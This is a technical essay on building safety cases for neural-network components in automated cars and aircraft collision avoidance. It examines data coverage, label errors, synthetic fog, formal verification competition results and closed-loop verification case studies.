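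The same difficulty arises in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to be both representative and complete. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes checking representativeness first, because adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier check of completeness. But adding data afterwards to cover missing combinations changes the distribution. One set can pass both checks only if it is large enough for the rarest combination to appear at its natural rate. If that rate is one image in 100,000, the set needs about 100,000 images to contain a single example.

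### 1,728 combinations

Completeness is manageable when the list of conditions is short and closed. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, UK hospitals use four models of MRI scanner, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. Completeness is harder to achieve for roads. DR5 refers to the six features in the robustness requirement MLR2, which have 1,728 possible combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). DR5 requires only the viable ones, but ruling out sun glare after dark, for example, still leaves 1,296.

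One image of each combination would prove that the team had considered it and might expose a gross failure, but it would establish almost nothing about performance. A detector that misses half the signs in dense fog still has an even chance of finding the one in the picture. To conclude with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, a team needs it to find 59 signs without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Covering all 1,728 combinations would take 101,952 signs. Each must be a separate encounter, because 59 frames of one sign are nearly identical.

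Even then, the result would cover only the listed features. Adding four seasons and three kinds of road would raise the number of combinations to 20,736, and adding ten types of sign would raise it to 207,360. The list omits snow and scratched lenses, although Gauerhof and colleagues require images that reflect such lens wear. Each value also covers a range. "High" fog includes many densities, and a single image samples only one. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification of the feature list, and that justification is as important to the safety case as the images.

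Real images cannot fill all these cells. Of the 1,728 combinations, 1,296 include some fog. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has 101 images according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), so it could cover at most 8% of the foggy combinations. *FogDrive* (2026) notes that researchers can record the severity of real fog but not choose it, and that light and traffic change along with the fog. Fog may therefore be only part of the reason a detector does worse on foggy images.

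Researchers at the German Aerospace Center measured coverage for a system that has only five inputs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Divided into intervals, these give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then reduced the number in two steps:

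1. They ignored the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was constant in their scenarios. This left 192,000 combinations.
2. They removed encounters in which the aircraft could not meet in the remaining time or were already moving apart. This left 76,416.

Their existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is no surprise, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. Before the second step, the rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, an average of about 300 rows for each combination covered.

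The second reduction excludes cases in which wrong advice could endanger diverging aircraft. For example, if the pilot's aircraft is below another and descending, a mistaken instruction to climb could create a conflict. Stefani and colleagues call this reduction conservative because diverging aircraft are not in danger, but wrong advice is part of the danger under test. Because of the first reduction, even 100% coverage would provide no evidence about an intruder that climbs or descends. They do warn that a covered combination is only one that somebody has tried, and that the system may still behave wrongly there. They add that a network can treat inputs as similar when an engineer would distinguish them, so uniform coverage of the inputs may not give uniform coverage of what the network has learned.

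### Missing and inaccurate labels

DR3 requires a box to contain the whole sign, but it doesn't limit the size of the box or require annotators to label every sign. For pedestrians, Gauerhof and colleagues require boxes to be at most 10% too large and everyone in the picture to be correctly labelled. Recent evidence suggests that missing labels are a bigger problem than oversized boxes.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowdworkers relabel four widely used data sets. Some marked every object they could find over three rounds, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The number of objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a set of street scenes, from 39,597 to 63,348, and by 5% in Cityscapes. The additional objects were mainly small, partly hidden or densely packed. Some of those in KITTI lay in areas that the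 original annotators had deliberately left out, so part of the increase reflects a difference in convention. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the crowdworkers largely agreed, 2.4% were missing from the original labels and 5.5% had badly placed boxes.

The stricter count is fairer to the original annotators, but it is the wrong one for a detector that has to find a stop sign 80 metres away. At that distance, a sign 75 centimetres across is only about 16 pixels tall in a high-definition image with a 60-degree field of view, and annotators tend to leave out objects that small.

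Missing labels also distort test scores. A detector is not penalised for overlooking an unlabelled sign, and if it finds the sign, the detection is counted as a false alarm. Penquitt and colleagues scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. On KITTI, the average precision of one of them, YOLOv8-L, fell from 0.75 to 0.27, largely because it had learned to ignore objects that were missing from the old labels. On Cityscapes it rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The ranking of detectors changed little, so a developer can still use the old labels to choose between models. But a safety case that relies on a fixed minimum, such as the 0.90 for stop signs, depends on the scores themselves, so it has to state how small a sign the annotators were supposed to label.

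The checks described for DR3 would not necessarily reveal any of this. Inspecting a random sample of boxes shows whether the boxes are accurate but can't find signs that have no box, so the checkers have to search whole images. Software helps only partly. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations in KITTI were missing or inaccurate, and that automatic detection missed up to 66% of the errors. Corrections by poor annotators could add more errors than they removed.

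### Whether synthetic images count

The team in the AMLAS example has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. This makes the data more complete but weakens the case that they are relevant, because the team now also has to show that the network responds to artificial rain as it would to real rain. Detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this gap to differences in the appearance of objects, weather, sensors, backgrounds and the composition of scenes.

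Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested whether training on synthetic fog helps detectors in real fog. They added synthetic fog to clear images from a training set of 270,000, trained detectors with and without it, and tested them on 1,140 images of real fog. The detector trained on clear images had a mean average precision of 0.065, and the two trained on synthetic fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. When tested in synthetic fog, however, the detectors trained on fog did better than the one trained on clear images. A team that trained and tested on the same synthetic fog would therefore have wrongly concluded that its training data had prepared the detector for real fog.

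All three scores on real fog are very low, while a detector trained on real foggy images from the same collection reached 0.255. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change in cameras and roads rather than from the fog. Training on synthetic fog before real fog improved scores by up to 0.012 over training on real fog alone, but only after the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. At the usual rate, it made the results worse.

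It is also not enough for synthetic images to look realistic. In 440 comparisons, people preferred the new fog to an older method's 93% of the time, but it did not significantly improve detection. An expert's approval of synthetic images is easy to include in a safety case, but it does not show that the images work for the network.

The case for synthetic images is stronger in testing. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) examined a detector of people in the dark. On real images its performance seemed steady at all light levels, but fewer than 100 people in the test set were very dimly lit, too few to reveal a drop. The researchers then darkened 500 well-lit examples step by step, imitating the camera's noise. The detector's score fell from about 30% to 10% or less, and it found nobody in the darkest images, at least when the camera settings stayed the same.

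They also checked the method by comparing real dark images with artificially darkened ones of matching brightness, using 500 of each in three separate runs. On most measures, the detector scored about the same on both. The scores differed when the test required very precise boxes, perhaps because people label dark images less accurately. The comparison supports using the synthetic images at light levels where real ones exist. But the detector failed completely at the edge of that range and below it, where there are few or no real images to compare with.

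This evidence makes it hard to accept the proposal in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that adding simulated hazardous scenes to the test set provides objective evidence that a system meets its requirements in extreme conditions. A failure on such a scene is useful because engineers can investigate it and look for a real counterpart. A pass is much weaker evidence until someone has shown that results on the simulated scenes match results on real ones. Paterson and colleagues describe no such comparison for their synthetic rain. They had too few real images of heavy rain, but if they had any, they could test the detector on those and on synthetic images of similar severity, and report the two results separately.

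## The claims about training, testing and robustness of the network

A good detector needs more than sufficient data. Developers also have to choose a kind of network, train it many times and pick one of the results, and then somebody has to show that the chosen network meets its requirements. AMLAS covers the development in stage 4 and the verification in stage 5.

### Choosing and training the network

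The top claim of stage 4, G4.1, is that the development of the model is sufficient. It rests on G4.2, that the selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data, and on G4.3, that the development approach is sufficient. Engineers support G4.3 by claiming that the type of model (G4.5), its parameters (G4.6) and the development process (G4.7) are each appropriate for meeting the requirements. The evidence for all three is the model development log, in which the team records its decisions and reasons.

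For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because it has already worked in automated driving. They start from the parameters of a network trained for an autonomous truck because the scenes should look similar and reusing the parameters saves computing time. They then train many candidates and keep those that satisfy SR1 (missed signs) and SR2 (false alarms). They select one of these that no other candidate beats on one requirement without doing worse on the other.

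A log of the team's reasons does not prove that those reasons were good. The truck network is the most doubtful choice. Its parameters depend on images that the team in the example never checked against the data requirements of stage 3, and a truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's. Before accepting G4.6, an assessor could reasonably ask the team to check those images against the same requirements.

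Wozniak and colleagues divide the same ground into more goals. Their G10 series covers the design, and their G11 series covers implementation and training. The main ones are:

| Goal | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G10.1 | The design follows from the ML requirement | If the requirement refers to the network's uncertainty, the design must calculate it |
| G10.2 | The design is comprehensible, correct, robust and verifiable | Well-known designs, suitable settings for training |
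| G10.3 | The design suits the target hardware | The car's computer can run the network |
| G10.4 | The design manages hazardous failures acceptably | Mechanisms that detect and mitigate failures |
| G11.2 | The implementation follows good practice | Certified tools, a strongly typed programming language |
| G11.5 | The trained model is robust | Tests with corner cases, adversarial examples and injected faults |
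| G11.6, G11.7 | The model meets the requirement on the target platform, despite differences from the training platform | The network still finds the sign on the car's own processor |
| G11.8, G11.9 | People understand the model's semantics and can interpret its decisions | Rules extracted from the network |

G11.2 comes from conventional software. A strongly typed language prevents some programming errors, but it does not affect whether the network has learned to recognise a faded sign. G11.7 is more useful than it looks, because developers often round a network's parameters to make it run faster on a small processor, and the rounding can turn a borderline detection into a miss.

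Wozniak and colleagues require every goal for their pedestrian-avoidance system because it falls under the strictest integrity level of ISO 26262. They suggest that a network which recognises hand gestures to control the radio might not need checks on corner cases. They leave it to later work to determine which goals each level requires.

### Testing the chosen network

Picking the best of many candidates by test score inflates the winner's score. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, each with a true detection rate of 94%, just short of a required 95%, and tests them on 1,000 signs. Each detector has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 88%. The actual chance is lower because the detectors will miss many of the same signs, but the team will still tend to pick a detector that scored above its true rate.

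Claim G5.2 of stage 5 states that verification is independent of development. That independence weakens each time the team retrains a model and tests it again on the same verification data, so a safety case should state how often the team has used that data.

The top claim, G5.1, is that the model satisfies a given ML safety requirement. Besides independence, its support comes from testing, formal verification or both:

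| Branch | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | G5.5 | The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement |
| Testing | G5.9 | The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement |
| Testing | G5.6 | The test platform sufficiently represents the operational one |
| Formal | G5.7 | A proof shows that the model has the specified properties |
| Formal | J5.2 | Those properties sufficiently represent the intent of the requirement |
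| Formal | G5.8 | The formal model sufficiently represents the trained network and its environment |

J5.2 is a justification, and GSN does not attach evidence to justifications. This is an odd choice here, because a correct proof is worthless if it proves the wrong property.

G5.9 is difficult to support even in the worked example. Paterson and colleagues add images that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They state that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. However, they test it against the minimum mean average precision of 0.90 and don't show the foggy images to drivers. If good drivers miss very few of those signs, the detector could pass the test and still do worse than they do.

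According to Schwalbe and colleagues, verification and validation alone can't give enough confidence in a network for automated driving. Testers always assume something about the cases between their tests. If a detector finds a sign from 60 metres and from 40, they expect it to find the sign from 50. But a change too small to see can alter a network's output, so a tester who sees the network pass on one image doesn't know which similar images it would also pass on. No one can list all the features the network relies on and test each one. Public roads also change over time and produce rare scenes that no test set includes.

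Schwalbe and colleagues therefore call for evidence of three kinds:

- from the creation of the network: specifications and guidelines for its design, data and training;
- from mechanisms around it, such as filters on its inputs or a check that pedestrians do not vanish in clear sight;
- from verification and validation, including tests, inspection and, where possible, formal proof.

They argue convincingly that testing leaves a gap, but less convincingly that the other evidence fills it. They concede that there is too little field experience with networks in automated driving for best practice to fill the gap, and they do not assess how much each method contributes. A careful training specification and a plausibility check may both help, but an assessor has no way to combine them into a level of confidence.

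### Local robustness

A formal proof can settle how far a pass extends around one image. The usual property is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x, for changes up to size ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than ε.

Testing can't establish this because there are too many images to check. A tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, each value can go up, go down or stay the same. That allows 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

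Verification tools calculate bounds on a network's output. For example, a toy network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output s = 1.5 − a − b. It reports a stop sign whenever s is positive. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so s is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the tool can't yet rule out a missed sign. It then considers two cases. If x is positive or zero, b is 0, and if x is negative, a is 0. In both cases s is at least 0.5, which proves that the network always reports the sign. Every neuron that some inputs switch on and others switch off may need such a split, and n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, so tools often run out of time.

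Local robustness does not imply correctness. A detector that misses a faded sign in an image and in every similar image is locally robust at that image, and a detector that never reports anything is robust at every image. Researchers therefore also measure certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a network's classification is correct and provably stays correct under every allowed change.

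### The fog plot

Small independent changes to pixels don't resemble weather. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that properties based on such changes can lose the meaning that matters for safety. They suggest DeepCert, a method that replaces arbitrary changes with a model of fog, where ε is the amount of fog. DeepCert can verify that no amount below a given ε causes a misclassification in any image of the verification set. In an illustrative plot, the detector's mean average precision falls as the fog thickens and drops below the required 0.90 beyond ε = 0.5. They write that if normal operation never brings that much fog, engineers may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirements.

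The plot alone doesn't sufficiently support that conclusion. The guarantee applies only to images in the verification set, and a sign in any other image might disappear at ε = 0.1. Deriving a failure rate for the road from such results requires a separate argument about how often each kind of image occurs.

The plot also shows an average, whereas the guarantee concerns each image. The mean average precision could be 0.90 even if the detector lost some signs in much thinner fog. DeepCert might therefore be able to guarantee every image only below a level far lower than 0.5. A detector can also misplace its boxes, as well as misclassify signs. Paterson and colleagues would use another method to verify that small changes do not cause missed detections.

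Someone also has to work out what weather each value of ε corresponds to. In a simple model, fog replaces a share ε of the light in every pixel with uniform grey, so a value of 0.5 halves the contrast. In real fog, this share grows with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light gets through. By that definition, a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, and 91% when it is 100 metres. On this reading, a limit of 0.5 excludes a good deal of ordinary fog.

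A uniform fog model also puts too much fog on nearby objects and leaves out the glow around headlamps. Even a correct proof covers only the fog in the model, and Mohamed and Huang's detectors showed that results in synthetic fog can carry over poorly to real fog. Claim G5.8 is the place to address this, for example with photographs of signs in real fog of known visibility.

Fog is one of many conditions that can change after deployment. In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues object that AMLAS does not sufficiently address such changes, such as frost and dimmer light. They call a component reliable if potential changes in its environment leave its performance "reasonably unaffected". Their extension, AMLAS-r, adds reliability arguments, which developers present alongside the safety arguments before deployment.

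AMLAS already requires robustness, and the stop-sign requirement MLR2 includes darkness, though not frost. But MLR2 sets a minimum score, not a limit on how much performance may change. A detector that scores 0.99 on a clear day and 0.91 in frost passes a minimum of 0.90 despite a marked decline. One that scores 0.60 in all weather would meet any limit on change but be useless. A safety case could sensibly include both kinds of requirement, but "reasonably" would need a number derived from an analysis of the vehicle, as the 95% in SR1 was.

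### What verification tools could prove in 2026

Paterson and colleagues write that formal methods do not scale to the networks in many industrial applications. An annual competition makes it possible to check how far this still holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Tool makers propose many of the problems and vote on which to include, so this is not a success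 rate for industrial networks. The results varied greatly between sets:

| Network | Size | Property | Results of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ten properties of the advice | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
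| A reduced YOLO detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 proofs in 72 problems |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters each | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 | 123 proofs in 200 problems |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with binary parameters | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after changes of five different sizes | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 problems |

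VGG-16 is as large as many networks in practical use, so the number of parameters is not the only obstacle. If the changes are small enough, most neurons stay on or stay off, so the tool has few cases to split. Ladner and colleagues do not state the size of the changes for VGG-16, so the 18 proofs may be for very small changes.

The reduced YOLO comes closest to the stop-sign detector, but its images have 8,112 values, while a high-definition frame has over six million. The property is also weaker than a safety case would need. The benchmark's description requires some box to still predict the same object with enough confidence, but gives no limit on the error in the box's position, which is what SR3 concerns.

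The traffic-sign result suggests that high test accuracy does not ensure robustness. Two of the three classifiers label more than 95% of German test images correctly, yet in 80% of the problems α,β-CROWN found a change to the image that made the classifier mislabel it. The problems use only nine images, which is too few to estimate a general failure rate, but no tool proved robustness for any of the problems.

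Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of images on which the tool timed out after 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

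A safety case that includes a proof also depends on the program that produced the proof. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. A false proof in that set could easily go unnoticed because the set's makers had removed most cases with counterexamples. ACT also made ten errors on other problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no recorded errors.

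Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs of the properties they verify. If a separate, simpler program could check those proofs, an assessor would no longer have to trust the tool. The proofs would still leave a gap, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and the car's processor rounds. For an image very close to the boundary between two outputs, rounding can change the network's output, so engineers have to address it under G5.8.

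### Whether anyone understands the network

Neither a test nor a robustness proof establishes why a network gives its answers. Wozniak and colleagues make understanding a goal in its own right, but note that neural networks are hard to interpret. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, show what an argument for it might look like. Their top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and it rests on three others:

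- Right method: it provides the type of interpretation that the claim requires and is faithful to how the model works.
- Right context: the interpretation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- Right format: those people can understand it.

The explanations engineers have to provide depend heavily on the context. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while an automated car's decisions may need explaining only after an incident. Developers need to understand the model as a whole to predict where it will fail.

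Faithfulness is the hardest part to support. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow, but deep neural networks are not, so engineers usually rely on explanations that approximate them. Ward and Habli cite research showing that even explanations that closely match a model's outputs can mislead, because they may not capture causes, several very different ones may fit equally well, and a small change to the input can produce a different one. A user's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

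Ward and Habli avoid the problem in their own example by making a modest claim. In a system from the AI company DeepMind, one network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in a similar order, so they can follow the steps and inspect the map. Ward and Habli count this as transparency of the system's logic and state that neither network is interpreted. A clinician may notice that the map is wrong, but if the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician has no explanation of how the second network reached it.

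An engineer could support a similar claim for the stop-sign car by showing that one network finds signs and a separate program decides when to brake. This separation would help investigators trace an accident to the network or the program, but it would not show that the network reasons correctly from the relevant features, as Schwalbe and colleagues require. A common form of evidence for such reasoning is a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Schwalbe and colleagues consider heatmaps less expressive than methods that extract rules, though few of those methods work on modern networks.

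For some worries, an experiment is more convincing than an explanation. If the team suspects that the detector recognises junctions instead of signs, it can erase the signs from images and paste them into scenes without junctions. A detector that still reports the erased signs, or misses the pasted ones, has probably learned the wrong cue. If the detector passed, that would be evidence against this suspicion only, and the team would need a new experiment for each other suspicion.

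## Arguing from a model of the whole control loop

Tests and proofs about a network alone don't show whether the car stops. Kaur and colleagues offer two patterns for arguing about the whole control loop, "modular" and "holistic". They share the same top three claims but differ in how they treat the network.

### A safe model and a faithful one

The top claim, G1, is that the real system has some safety property, for example that a car never hits a wall. To reason about this mathematically, engineers write a model of everything except the network: equations for how the car moves and what its sensors measure. The network is already a mathematical function, so they can join it to the model unchanged. G1 then rests on two claims:

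- G2: the model, joined to the network, has the safety property.
- G3: the model is a valid representation of the real system without its network.

Earlier safety cases for systems without neural networks used the same split. It works best when G3 puts a number on the model's maximum error. For example, if the real car always stays within 10 cm of the position the model predicts, and the car in the model always stays more than 10 cm from the wall, then the real car never touches the wall. In the examples of Kaur and colleagues, G3 gives no figure for the model's accuracy and G2 requires only a distance greater than zero, so even a small error in the model could invalidate the argument.

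### Two ways to support G2

The modular pattern uses assume/guarantee reasoning. Engineers assume that a component has some property, show that the system is safe on that assumption, and then show separately that the component has the property. If M is the model, N the network, M ∥ N the two joined in a loop, and φ the assumed property, the inference is:

1. For every network N′ that has property φ, M ∥ N′ is safe.
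2. N has property φ.
3. Therefore M ∥ N is safe.

Suppose a device has to keep a quantity x between −2 and 2. At each step x halves on its own and the network adds a correction u, so the next value is 0.5x + u. Let φ be the property that u stays between −1 and 1 whenever x is in the safe range. The next value is then at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and at least −2, so if x starts in the safe range, it always stays there. The proof relies only on the network satisfying φ, which a verification tool can check on the network alone. Engineers can also retrain the network without redoing the proof about the loop, as long as φ still holds.

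The difficult part is choosing φ, which must be strong enough to make the loop safe but weak enough for the network to satisfy. For a network that steers, a bound on the output may be enough. For a network that processes camera images, φ has to refer to what the images show, and nobody can write that as a formula over pixels.

The holistic pattern needs no φ, because a tool analyses M ∥ N directly. But the tool has to track the physics and the network together over many steps. According to Kaur and colleagues, as of 2020 this kind of verification had worked only for networks that act as controllers. For networks that process camera images, engineers had to rely on falsification, an automated search for inputs that break a requirement.

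Kaur and colleagues work through one case study for each pattern. They describe both as illustrations and do not try to convince the reader that either system is safe. The case studies are still useful for finding where such an argument is weakest.

### A racing car in a hallway

The holistic case study uses a system that Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, built and tested. A car a tenth of full size drives through a hallway with right-angled turns. A LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, sends its readings to a small network, and the network sets the steering angle ten times a second. The throttle stays constant. These equations describe the car's motion:

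- ẋ = v cos θ and ẏ = v sin θ
- v̇ = −cₐv + cₐcₘ(u − cₕ)
- θ̇ = v tan δ / (l₁ + l₂)

Here x and y give the position, v the speed, θ the heading, δ the steering angle and u the throttle, and a dot means a rate of change. The distances l₁ and l₂ from the centre of mass to the front and rear of the car are both 0.225 metres. The researchers measured the constants cₐ = 1.633, cₘ = 0.2 and cₕ = 4 on the car. At their throttle setting of 16, the speed levels off at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 metres per second. The equations ignore sideways slip, which is small at such speeds.

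The LiDAR model uses simple geometry. If a wall is at distance d, a ray at angle ω from the perpendicular to the wall should return a reading of d / cos ω. Near a corner, a ray might reach any of four walls, and the model picks the wall by comparing the ray's angle with the angles of the corners. The model assumes the sensor has no noise, so every ray returns the exact distance to the wall it hits.

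Even this ideal sensor is hard to verify. If the wall is one metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a ray pointing straight at it by less than a millimetre. But a ray at 75 degrees to that one reads 3.86 metres, and at 76 degrees it reads 4.13 metres, so one degree of uncertainty about the heading becomes 27 cm of uncertainty in one of the network's inputs.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a reachability analysis tool. It starts with a set of possible positions and calculates a set containing every state the car could reach by the next step, then repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets includes a collision, no run of the model can end in one. The calculated sets are always somewhat too large and the excess builds up, so the researchers divided the 20 cm starting range into slices of 5 mm or less. When Verisig could not determine which wall a ray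 would hit, it had to follow each possibility separately.

They checked whether the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. The margin matters because the equations treat the car as a point. Kaur and colleagues require only a distance greater than zero, so a car whose centre is 1 cm from the wall would meet their requirement in the model even though its body would already have hit the wall.

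| LiDAR rays used | Networks tried | Networks verified |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 41 | 2 | 1, apart from 2 of its 100 slices |
| 61 | 2 | 0 |

The real sensor has 1,081 rays. With 41 rays, verifying a single slice took 3.3 hours on average. Only about a tenth of the total verification time was spent on the network, and the rest was spent on the car and especially the LiDAR. Faster methods for verifying networks would therefore not have solved the problem by themselves.

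### The same networks on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with each of the twelve 21-ray networks, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They made ten runs per network with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with the surfaces left as they were. Added up by whether Verisig had verified the network, the results are:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
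|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. In the hallway with its shiny surfaces uncovered, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, and another in eight.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when no reflections occur. Their counts show little correlation, since 91% of runs were safe with the verified networks and 90% with the others. The comparison is a little unfair to verification, because Verisig failed to finish on the other five networks rather than finding them unsafe. But a proof is supposed to exclude every crash, and runs with the verified networks ended in six crashes in a hallway the researchers had prepared to match the model.

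In the safety case, the fault lies in the claim that the LiDAR model is accurate, which supports G3 together with a claim about the equations of motion. Kaur and colleagues base the LiDAR claim on the known shape of the hallway and an ideal LiDAR, and they name validating such models as a main problem for future work. Ivanov and colleagues could later imitate the LiDAR faults quite well by deleting five rays near the corner in simulation. Four of the networks then completed between 24% and 83% of their runs safely. The team could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

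A longer proof does not remove this problem. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car in a single lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. They also found that the written specification of their case study was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. After trying to repair the inconsistencies, they found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to faults in the simulated environment. If a team trains a network in such a simulator and writes its proof from the specification, G3 can already be false before the team builds a car.

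### Emergency braking beyond the radar's range

The modular case study comes from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). In it, a car on a desert highway approaches a stationary one. The moving car's radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, its automatic brakes rely on a neural network that decides whether camera images contain a car.

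A car at speed v that reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a steady rate a needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop. With a delay of half a second, and braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road or 4 on a wet one, the distances are:

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 29 m |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 49 m |
| 70 mph | 86 m | 138 m |

At 30 mph, the car can stop in time using radar alone. At 70 mph, a car that reacts only when the radar detects the obstacle will hit it at about 62 mph, even on a dry road. Avoiding a collision at highway speed therefore depends almost entirely on the network.

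G1 is the claim that if the car starts farther away than its braking distance, it never hits the stationary car. That leaves very little time for perception. If the braking distance excludes the perception delay, a car at 70 mph that starts one metre beyond that distance covers the extra metre in about a thirtieth of a second, roughly one frame of video.

The assumed property φ is that the network never misclassifies the stationary car. To argue for φ without checking every possible image, Kaur and colleagues use a stand-in for the network. Researchers place the car at sampled positions, generate an image for each, record the network's answers and interpolate between them. The result is a simple function that predicts from the car's position whether the network will recognise it. S is the set of positions where the stand-in predicts a failure. The argument below G1 then runs as follows:

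| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G3 | The model represents the real system accurately | None (undeveloped) |
| G4 | The model is safe when joined to a network that has φ | Falsification with a tool called Breach |
| G5 | The network makes no mistakes on images from S | Test results, and a claim that the sampling was sufficient |
| G6 | The network makes no mistakes on images outside S | None (undeveloped) |

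### Testing the argument for φ

If G5 and G6 were both true, φ would follow, and φ and G4 together would imply G2, but G4, G5 and G6 are each weaker than they look.

To support G4, Breach scores each simulated run by how close the car comes to the obstacle and searches for starting conditions that push the score below zero. Such conditions may exist even if it finds none. If one starting condition in a thousand led to a collision, a thousand random trials would find no collisions with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A guided search will often do better, but there is no figure for how much better. Dreossi and colleagues write that nobody can expect to prove systems of this kind correct, and present their method as a way to find faults. A safety case that cites a search that found no collisions as evidence for G4 should describe how thorough the search was.

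Dreossi and colleagues report discouraging results for G6. They built stand-ins for two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, that also took picture brightness into account. On 300 random pictures, the stand-in disagreed with AlexNet 26 times and with Inception-v3 52 times. Any picture that the network got wrong after the stand-in predicted it would get it right would refute G6. The reported counts don't distinguish these pictures from false alarms, where the stand-in predicted an error that the network didn't make, and which don't undermine G6.

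S contains the positions where the stand-in predicts the network will fail, so G5 is true only if all these predictions are wrong. If the stand-in is accurate, G5 is false unless S is empty. The argument would work better with a deliberately pessimistic stand-in that flags every doubtful position, because testing could then clear those positions. Building one is hard, and Kaur and colleagues ask for new techniques to support G6.

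φ itself is false for both classifiers that Dreossi and colleagues tested. AlexNet tended to miss a car in the middle of the road, and Dreossi and colleagues list three starting conditions from which this led to a simulated collision, including 25 mph at a distance of 40 metres. All three involved pictures with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaur and colleagues assume that only the position of the stationary car varies, so their argument would not cover changes in lighting even if it were completed.

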